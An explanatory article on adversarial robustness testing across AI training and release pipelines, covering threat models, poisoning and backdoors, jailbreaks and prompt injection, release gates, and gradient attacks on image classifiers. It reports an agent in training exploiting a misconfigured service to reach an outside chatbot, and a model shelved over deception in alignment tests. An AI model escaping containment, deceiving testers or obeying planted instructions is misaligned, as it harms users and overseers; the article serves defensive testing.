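# Adversarial Robustness Testing in AI Training and Release Pipelines

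## What is adversarial robustness testing, and which models is it for?

Adversarial robustness testing means deliberately attacking a machine-learning model to find out whether it still behaves acceptably when someone tries to make it fail. Testers automate the attacks, usually run many at a time, and record how many succeed. Researchers first tested spam filters and image classifiers this way. The method now also covers the perception systems of cars and robots, large language models, and agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as a web browser or an email account.

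Adversarial robustness testing searches for the worst inputs an attacker could find or build, whereas an ordinary accuracy test reports a model's average performance on typical inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. They add that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on robustness.

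A face-matching system at a border compares a live photo of the traveller with the passport photo, computes a similarity score, and accepts the traveller if the score clears a threshold. In ordinary use, it can wrongly accept a stranger or reject the passport's rightful holder. Apila (2026) measured both error rates for a small face-recognition model in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, with the European Union's new Entry/Exit System for non-EU travellers in mind. At a threshold of 0.492, the model rejected none of 3,652 pairs of posed portraits of the same person and accepted about seven in every million pairs of strangers.

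Apila then tried morphs. A morph blends the faces of two people into one photograph. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain the danger in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. If one of the two submits the blend with a passport application and the agency issues a genuine document, both can travel on it, because the photograph looks enough like each of them to pass a border guard or a face matcher. At the same threshold of 0.492, the model matched 73% of 2,175 morphs to both people in the blend. Raising the threshold to 0.725, the strictest in the study, cut that share to 0.2%, but the model then rejected about 6% of genuine pairs. These are laboratory figures for one model, the morphs came from a different photo collection than the portraits, and a real border has further checks. The weakness is not limited to small models, however. In a talk covered by Biometric Update's *NIST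 sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed that leading developers' ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

### Threat models

A tester has to state what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend, because no test covers attackers in general. These assumptions are called the threat model. In the passport case, the attacker might want one document that works for two people and know nothing about the face matcher. She might be able to change a single photograph, before the agency prints it, and spend the price of a phone app and a passport application. This attacker is quite plausible, since Ngan and Grother report that morphing tools are widely available, sometimes free, and require little expertise.

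A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for researchers who propose defences, argues that without one, either no experiment can disprove the claim or a trivial one can. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues write that testers grant it to measure a system against the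 worst case. Black-box attackers are also less limited than one might expect. Against image classifiers, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can often build a substitute model, develop a white-box attack against it, and use that attack on the target.

Deciding how much computing power and how many queries to allow the attacker is harder. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues against artificial limits on computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps, on the grounds that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is not usefully more robust than one that takes one second. This argument is persuasive when the attacker has a copy of the model. But when the model is behind a company's interface, the company can cap the number of queries and ban suspicious accounts, and Vassilev and colleagues list both as defences.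 A limit therefore belongs in the threat model only when something in the deployed system enforces it.

### Kinds of attack

Evasion is the oldest kind. The attacker alters an input at the time of use, without changing the model. The classic tool is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a road sign with a few black and white stickers that a vision system misreads. Cruder changes, such as a passport morph, also work. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

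Poisoning happens earlier, while someone is building the model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples. For instance, developers of large models collect text and images from lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself, perhaps by publishing a pre-trained model with a backdoor, which is a hidden reaction to a trigger that only the attacker knows. Researchers have found backdoors that survive when another developer trains the model further for a new purpose.

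In a confidentiality attack, the attacker questions a model to recover its training data, learn whether a given person's record was in that data, or copy the model. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, also counts theft of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation) as a confidentiality attack. In its taxonomy, NIST calls this family privacy attacks.

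Language models introduced attacks written in ordinary language. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, the user may ask the model to play a character without scruples, or write the request in an encoding that safety training did not cover. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions that override the application's own, for example to make a customer-service bot reveal its system prompt. One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will later read, and the victim is usually the user. For example, an assistant with access to an inbox might read a planted email and forward private messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving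 instructions and data through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them.

### Stress tests and adversarial tests

A model can fail without any attacker, for example when a camera gets dirty, the light fails, or the people it encounters differ from those in its training data. A stress test examines a model under such harsh conditions. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause bad behaviour, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns naturally occurring change. They emphasise that evidence from one condition does not carry over to another.

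Apila's figures show the same thing within a single model. At a threshold of 0.567, it rejected none of the genuine pairs among the posed portraits, but 14% of those among photographs with freer expressions and lighting, which amount to a stress test. It accepted 42% of the morphs as matching both people. No one could have worked out any of these rates from the other two. The causes also differ, because an attacker, unlike bad lighting, responds to a new defence by looking for a way around it.

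Adversarial tests often use two measures. Robust accuracy, used for classifiers, is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each of them within a stated limit. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an attack finds permitted changes that make it get 400 of those 900 wrong. Accuracy is then 90%, and robust accuracy is at most 50%, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches under a stated procedure. If a tester tries to extract answers to 100 forbidden requests and gets 12, the ASR is 12%. A person, a rule or another model judges which answers count. An ASR also means little without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that the success rate of a hidden backdoor and the damage from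 a printed patch measure different risks.

A model is robust only if no change within the limit makes it fail, so one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, provided the judge was right to call it a success. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because another attack might succeed and testers can't try every possible change. A colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may shift each by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a common limit in research, each number has up to 17 possible values and the image has up to about 10^3,780 variants. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for the inputs tested, and a better attack can only lower it. Likewise, a measured ASR is a lower bound on what the best attacker within the same threat model could achieve.

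For some classifiers, researchers can prove mathematically that no input change below a certain size alters the answer. But the guarantee covers only the changes that the proof describes, and obtaining it tends to reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those of modern cryptography, so the evidence for most defences is that they have worked against the attacks people have tried.

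### From research exercise to required evidence

By 2004 researchers had shown how to get messages past spam filters, but the field took its present shape in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, worked out how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster method in 2014. Researchers soon proposed defences, but most were later broken. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients* presented attacks on seven published defences in 2018, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more in 2020. The inventors had often tested their defences only against weak or standard attacks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that after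 a decade of work even the "toy" problem of defending against tiny changes to an image remains largely unsolved.

They are even more pessimistic about language models, which most of the research now studies. Image classifiers had clear definitions of an error and clear limits on the attacker, but a chatbot's attacker may type anything, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Rando and colleagues also report a contrary view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler because a developer needs only to prevent certain behaviour, not to ensure the right answer to every input. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's draft of May 2026, written to support that article, covers adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria, which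 are the results set in advance as good enough. Its drafters disclaim any guarantee against all possible attacks. According to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high risk systems including biometrics*, the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, subject to formal adoption, to postpone the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

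In European law, "high-risk" describes a use, so the same technology can be high-risk in one setting and not in another. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including certain kinds of biometrics and border control, and some classes of product also count. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, classes a system as high-risk if it matches live camera feeds at a crossing point against connected databases. A system that only verifies travel documents falls outside the border-control category, even if it looks for morphs, but a morph detector is high-risk when an authority uses it to examine a visa application. The Service Desk's examples also place one-to-one checks, such as comparing a person's fingerprint with the one stored on her identity card, outside the biometric category. The document check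 that Apila studied would therefore probably not count as high-risk in law, although a successful attack on it could let the wrong person into a country.

People who work on AI safety often use "model" to mean a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, whose misuse could do great harm. Such a model might help someone find and exploit flaws in software. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that these safeguards have themselves become a target for high-stakes attacks. The passport forger wants the model to make a mistake, but someone using a jailbreak wants a correct and competent answer to a question the model should have declined, so testing a model against one kind of attack reveals little about how well it resists the other.

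A single system can be high-risk in both senses. The Service Desk's examples include software that assesses whether an asylum seeker's account is plausible. A provider that built this software on a frontier language model would have to test whether a sentence planted in a supporting document can change the assessment, and whether a user can get the underlying model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

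## Where in the pipeline do the tests run, and what does each result decide?

Developers attack their own models during training, whenever someone changes the model or the software around it, before release, and after release. The attacks can be much the same at each stage, but the stages differ in how many attacks run, who reads the results, and what happens when an attack succeeds.

The table shows a typical arrangement of tests for an assistant that reads a user's email, answers questions about it and can send messages. Its developer worries about indirect prompt injection through planted emails. The times are approximate because they depend on the model and the budget.

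| Stage | What runs | How long it takes | Who sees the result | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An automated attacker, in a loop with the training | As long as the training: days or weeks | The training team | The successful attack becomes a training example |
| Each change of model, prompt, tool or filter | A regression suite of some tens or hundreds of attacks | Minutes to an hour | The engineer who made the change | The change waits until someone fixes or excuses the failure |
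| Before release | A large campaign with new and held-out attacks, often including outside testers | Days to weeks | The safety team and whoever approves the release | Delay, stronger filters, narrower access or no release |
| After release | Scheduled re-tests, with newly discovered attacks added | Hours, every week or month | The security team | A new filter, the loss of a feature, or a return to an earlier version |

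### Attacks as training material

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In adversarial training, the developer reduces the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a paper that presents an open-source testing framework of the same name, credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with casting this as a min-max problem. For an image classifier, it looks like this:

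min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and θ its parameters. L is the loss, δ is the attacker's change to the image, ε is the limit on that change, and E is the average over the training data. The inner "max" is an attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer "min" is the training, which searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

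Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each image, a program works out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the total change back to the limit. It repeats this perhaps ten times, then updates the classifier's parameters to make the right label more likely for the altered image. Each attack step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten of them takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

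Adversarial training also tends to make a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. A variant called TRADES splits the loss into one term for unaltered images and one for altered ones, so the developer can choose the balance. Talluri notes that later researchers found TRADES produces gradient masking under some settings. In gradient masking, the calculation that guides an attack no longer leads to changes that would fool the classifier, even though such changes exist. This makes the classifier look more robust in a test than it is.

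The training loop works differently for a language model that reads email, because an email has no pixels and no obvious ε. An attacking program writes emails containing malicious instructions, the assistant processes them, and a judge records which ones succeeded, perhaps by checking whether the assistant sent anything to the attacker's address. The developer pairs each successful email with the correct behaviour, such as summarising the email and ignoring its instructions, and trains the model on the pairs. The attacking program then starts again on the updated model. The training data must also include ordinary emails, or the assistant may learn to treat every request as hostile. Google DeepMind described a programme of this kind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The company runs its attack suite continuously against successive versions of Gemini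 and has trained Gemini on injections that its automated attackers found.

A successful attack at this stage is useful to the developer and leads only to more training. A falling attack success rate shows that the model is learning to resist this attacker, but it is poor evidence of resistance to others, as a later section explains. Training on new attacks can also weaken resistance to old ones. Talluri describes a method by Dai and colleagues that helps classifiers keep their earlier resistance but does not guarantee resistance to kinds of attack left out of training.

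### Quick tests on every change

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers repeat after each change, even one that leaves the model untouched, to check that nothing has got worse. A new sentence in the email assistant's system prompt, telling it to act on requests from the user's manager, might give an attacker a way in. A new calendar tool gives an attacker who plants an email something else to misuse, and a looser filter may let through attacks that the previous one stopped.

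In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed one such arrangement for four weeks. The system under test was a marketing assistant, still internal, whose eight agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and shared the work of answering each question. Whenever a developer merged code into the main version, a program ran a bank of test questions on the new build. The bank grew from 59 questions to 133. Some were routine, while others contained prompt injections, attempts to extract personal data or references to features that did not exist.

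The gate promoted a build only if it met five thresholds. The build had to complete at least 80% of tasks, keep track of the conversation in at least 90% of multi-step research tests, pass at least 95% of safety tests, cite sources in at least 80% of the answers that needed them, and return 95% of its responses within 15 seconds. The gate rolled back any build that scored below 70% of a target and held the rest for engineers to examine. A build that failed 30% of safety tests would only be held, because its score of 70% is above the rollback line of 66.5% (70% of the 95% target).

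Of 38 runs, 36 ended in promotion, two in rollback and none in a hold. The rollbacks were the first two runs, in which only half of the answers that needed sources cited any. The median run took about seven minutes and the longest about thirteen, and each additional question added about six seconds. Running a gate like this on every merge is therefore practical.

The study offers much less evidence that the gate would catch a security regression. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the safety score, none of them changed. In the published results, the safety score changed only when the question bank changed. It was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 questions, 98% in every run with 88, and 96% in every run with 106. Either no code change in four weeks affected safety, or the tests were too coarse to detect the effect.

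The automated verdicts also matched human ones poorly. Two people reviewed 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but one agreed with the gate on only 67% and the other on 63%. Slowness explains part of the gap, since it was the only fault in 16 of the 20 answers that the gate had failed, and a reader can't see it in the text. But a second language model also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

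The code that decides whether to promote or roll back a build also needs testing, even if it is only a few lines long. Maiorano's illustrative pseudocode rolls back any build that scores below 70% of a target. As written, it would roll back a build for answering too quickly, because response time is the one measure where lower is better. The real gate evidently handled this correctly, since it promoted builds that responded within eight seconds.

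Strong attacks on image classifiers are slow to repeat after each change, so the Auto-ART framework, which contains more than 50 attacks, begins with faster checks. One is an index of how well the classifier separates different classes in its internal representation of images. Computing the index requires no attack and is about 30 times faster than running one. Another check looks for gradient masking. On a standard set of small images, Talluri found that the index ranked classifiers much as a full attack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, meaning that at least nine in ten pairs of classifiers came out in the same order. The masking check was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked classifiers it missed.

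A good score on the index might justify putting off the full attack until the evening. The index can't replace that attack before a release, because it ranks models but doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Talluri also notes that researchers have validated the index only on convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, and not on language models.

Auto-ART passes its findings to build tools in SARIF 2.1.0, a standard file format for reporting faults found by code checkers. Each entry can include the rule broken, a level such as "error" or "warning", and a location in a file. A build server that already reads this format can list successful attacks beside ordinary bugs and block a merge if the report contains an entry marked "error". The format suits source code better than models, because a model's mistake, such as misreading a road sign, can't be traced to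 a line in a file. The developer must also decide which attack results count as errors, and therefore which can block a merge.

### How to build a release gate

A release gate needs an acceptance criterion, and the developer should write it down before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to accept whatever the new model scored. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the safety document that accompanied Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about a test of biological capability. He agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next risk threshold, but he wants to know what score would have meant that it had.

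Criteria can be absolute or relative. An absolute criterion sets a fixed limit, such as allowing no more than 2% of attacks to succeed. All of Maiorano's thresholds were absolute, and some were generous. Task success was between 92% and 95% before the study, so a build could lose 12 points and still pass at 80%. A relative criterion compares the new version with the current one and would catch such a drop. But it permits a slow decline, because if each release may be one point worse than the last, the tenth may be ten points worse than the original. Developers can avoid both problems by combining an absolute limit with a comparison against a fixed reference version, using the same attacks for both. Using the same attacks matters because a change in the test can also change the result. Task success in Maiorano's study fell over the four weeks, probably because the newer questions were harder.

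Attacks also differ in the damage they do. It is embarrassing if the email assistant reveals its system prompt, but far worse if it forwards someone's inbox. A gate can account for this by scoring attacks by severity, say 1 point for a leaked prompt and 20 for a stolen inbox, and limiting the total. But a new version that fixed 20 prompt leaks and introduced one inbox theft would score the same as before. A sensible gate therefore also blocks the release for any critical finding, whatever the total.

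A build that fails a test should sometimes go ahead anyway, perhaps because the judge made a mistake or because another part of the product already stops the attack. A waiver is a recorded decision to let it through. It should name the failed test, the reason, the approver and an expiry date, since a waiver that doesn't expire in effect becomes the new threshold. The approver should preferably not be the person whose deadline is at stake. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the gravest risks, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting these rules, so they may change soon.

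Finally, the developer should keep some attacks out of training. An assistant that has trained on 400 planted emails will probably resist those 400, so testing it on them reveals little about how it will handle new ones. It is better to hold back whole families of attack, such as every email that hides its instructions in an attachment, than to split a collection at random. Attacking programs produce many near-copies, and a random split would put some on each side. Once engineers have studied a held-out attack and fixed the weakness behind it, they should move it to the regression suite and add a new attack to the held-out set.

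Maiorano describes no such reserve. Failed runs supplied new questions for the bank, and the developers used the same results to decide what to fix. Maiorano argues that the team did not simply tune the system to the test, because task success fell as the bank grew. But hard new questions can lower the average success rate even when developers have tuned a system to the old ones, so only questions the developers had never seen could show whether they had done so.

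### Regression or noise?

Suppose the email assistant's gate runs 500 attacks and requires the new version to be no worse than the old one. Ten attacks succeed against the old version and 15 against the new. The attack success rate has risen from 2% to 3%, and a strict gate would block the release.

The rise may be due to chance. If the 500 attacks are a random sample of those the assistant might face, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

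√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 0.0099,

or about one percentage point. The observed difference is also one percentage point. Two equally robust versions would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, nearly a third of the time. The gate therefore cannot tell a regression from noise.

Blocking only on a statistically significant rise would not solve the problem. With 500 attacks and the usual 5% significance level, a real increase from 2% to 3% would set off the gate only about one time in six. To detect such an increase 80% of the time, the developer needs about

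(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

attacks on each version. At six seconds per attack, the pace in Maiorano's study, 3,800 attacks take more than six hours if they run one after another, compared with 50 minutes for 500. That is acceptable overnight or before a release, but too slow for every merge.

The developer can do better by running the same attacks on both versions and examining those whose outcome changed. Suppose all ten attacks that beat the old version also beat the new one. Then five outcomes changed, all for the worse, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if changes in either direction were equally likely. If the two versions instead failed on entirely different attacks, fifteen outcomes got worse and ten got better, which is only weak evidence that the new version is less robust. In the most favourable case, where the new version fails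 on every attack that beat the old one, about 800 attacks are enough to detect the increase in failures.

These calculations assume that each attack is an independent test, which is often untrue. If a program generated the 500 emails from 20 templates, they provide an amount of evidence closer to 20 tests than to 500. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so an attack may fail once and later succeed against the same version. Running the tests twice on the old version shows how many results change because of this variation alone.

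When the result is unclear, the gate should hold the release while more attacks run. Someone should also read the five additional failures. If the model sent the user's inbox to a stranger in one of them, the developer has found a serious weakness, whether or not the true overall failure rate has risen.

### How the large developers decide

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the 日本時事新聞 article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold release.

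During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave well. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. These tests target the containment around a model rather than the model's own behaviour, which is the usual target of an attack suite. A failure can stop training. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers.

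Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This check would take place during training, long before release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

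Before OpenAI employees can use a model for everyday work, it has to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. Some look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past programming sessions to see how the new model would behave. Later, before a public release, an automated attack system checks the robustness of frontier models again, and outside testers examine the most capable ones. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a document that reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at any of the three stages.

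A bad test result can stop a commercially important release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. But the concern was the model's own conduct, including deception, rather than its resistance to attackers, so the case doesn't show that a poor score on an attack suite would also have stopped the release.

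OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine more than the finished product. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Anthropic often responds to risk by limiting what a model may do in public. It releases its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. A robustness result can therefore decide who gets access and how strict the filters are, as well as whether the model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, because the model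 was better at hacking than its predecessors. It accepted that the classifiers would also block some harmless requests.

### After release

A model can become easier to attack without changing, because people discover new attacks. Scheduled re-tests should therefore report results for old and new attacks separately. The developer repeats the old attacks to check whether the product's defenses have changed, perhaps through an update to a tool or filter, and runs the new ones to check whether they get past those defenses. A single combined score would hide whether product changes or new attacks caused a rise in successful attacks.

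A release decision can be reversed within weeks, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. To release the model "both safely and quickly", the company had tuned these safeguards to err on the side of caution, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models were back by 1 July, and that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the known technique. To learn whether the classifier also stops variations on it, testers would have to write new attacks designed to get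 past the classifier.

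## How are classifiers and perception models attacked and stressed?

An attack on an image classifier is usually a search for the permitted change that most increases the classifier's loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the problem as

maximise L(g(z), c) over all images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, c is its correct class, g is the classifier, and L is the loss. The function d measures the distance between two images, and ε is the maximum distance allowed. This is the inner problem of adversarial training, except that the classifier stays fixed because the tester wants to measure its robustness rather than improve it.

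The choice of d determines which changes the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed, regardless of how much. Researchers favour these limits partly because they are easy to compute with, and a later section covers how well they resemble real attacks.

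For other perception models, the tester changes the loss or the limit on the perturbation. She can attack a pedestrian detector by lowering its confidence that anyone is there. To test a printed patch, she limits its area and lets the colours inside vary freely. She also averages the loss over many angles, distances and lighting conditions, so that the patch still works as the camera moves.

### Projected gradient descent

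The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also drives most adversarial training. For an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the image, and η is the step size. P is the projection, which keeps the result within the limit and the valid brightness range. The step uses only the sign of each rate, so every number moves by the same amount.

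Suppose a toy classifier takes two-pixel images, with brightnesses a and b between 0 and 1. It computes m = b(10a − 4.7) + 0.3 and answers "stop sign" if m is positive and "speed limit" otherwise. The image (0.50, 0.40) shows a stop sign, and the classifier labels it correctly, with m = 0.42. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.10 and moves in steps of 0.06. She uses −m as the loss and wants to push m below zero.

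| Step | Rate at which m changes with a, b | Move | Image after trimming | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.420 |
| 1 | 4.0, 0.3 | Darken both pixels | (0.44, 0.34) | 0.198 |
| 2 | 3.4, −0.3 | Darken a, brighten b | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.020 |
| 3 | 4.0, −0.7 | Darken a, brighten b | (0.40, 0.46) | −0.022 |

At step 2, a would have reached 0.38, but the projection stopped it at 0.40. The second pixel moved the wrong way before turning back, because a gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed. A faster attack that jumps the full 0.10 along the first gradient would land on (0.40, 0.30), where m is 0.09 and the classifier still classifies the image correctly. A tester who ran only that attack would have counted this image as robust.

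Even for a real network with millions of parameters, one forward pass and one backward pass compute all the rates. The search can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, so testers often repeat it from several random starting points.

Croce and Hein found three weaknesses in ordinary PGD: its step size is fixed, it does not adjust to the number of steps available, and it does not react when progress stalls. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image found. The tester chooses only the number of steps. In a small demonstration on 50 images by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed RobustBench, plain PGD left one defended classifier with a robust accuracy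 of 58%, while two versions of APGD reduced it to 52%.

### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking, or false robustness due to misleading gradients, can be easy to cause. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. If p is extremely close to 1, the loss is almost flat, and the computer may round its gradient to exactly zero. PGD then makes no progress. A developer can produce this effect by multiplying all the classifier's raw scores by a large constant, which doesn't change any of its answers.

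Croce and Hein showed this on a published defence. The gradient was zero for almost every number in the image, and PGD achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack succeeded far more often. They therefore proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of correct class − best score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

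If the scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.4, so inflating the scores doesn't by itself block the attack's search for a wrong answer. For one defended model, the measured robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with a version of DLR.

Other defences mask gradients with an operation that has no useful slope, such as rounding. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of the operation. If the defence is random, she can average the gradient over many runs. Such corrections can change a test's result completely. Talluri describes how Kassis and colleagues retested diffusion purification, a defence in which an image-generating model adds noise to an input and then cleans it to try to remove any attack. Earlier tests had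 computed the gradients incorrectly and used too few random draws, and the defence collapsed when Kassis and colleagues fixed both faults.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that testers would not have to tune anything, combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, which tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn
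- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help

The first three attacks get 100 steps per run, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy even when they are about equally strong, because they may succeed on different images. On one classifier, robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD alone, 29.10% under FAB alone, and 26.93% under all four attacks together.

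The set includes Square Attack because it uses only the classifier's scores, so flat or misleading gradients don't affect it. One defence keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network, which makes the loss jagged. FAB, which uses gradients, failed on every image that a classifier with this defence got right, leaving robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as ordinary accuracy. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and the full set of attacks reduced it to 18.50%. When a gradient-free attack does much better than a gradient-based one, the tester should suspect gradient masking.

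Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the developers', who had restarted PGD 180 times.

The targeted attacks use most of the computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) presents a version of APGD that needs less computation and no target class, and is almost as effective as the targeted version. An attack like this could suit the tests that developers run after each change.

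### One limit or many?

Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows, so a measurement at a single ε gives only one point on a curve. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, a randomised classifier called JEM-10 got 91% of unaltered images right, about 48% at a limit of 4/255 and about 10% at 8/255. The result at 4/255 alone would not show that the classifier fails almost completely at twice that limit. The ranking of two classifiers can also change with ε.

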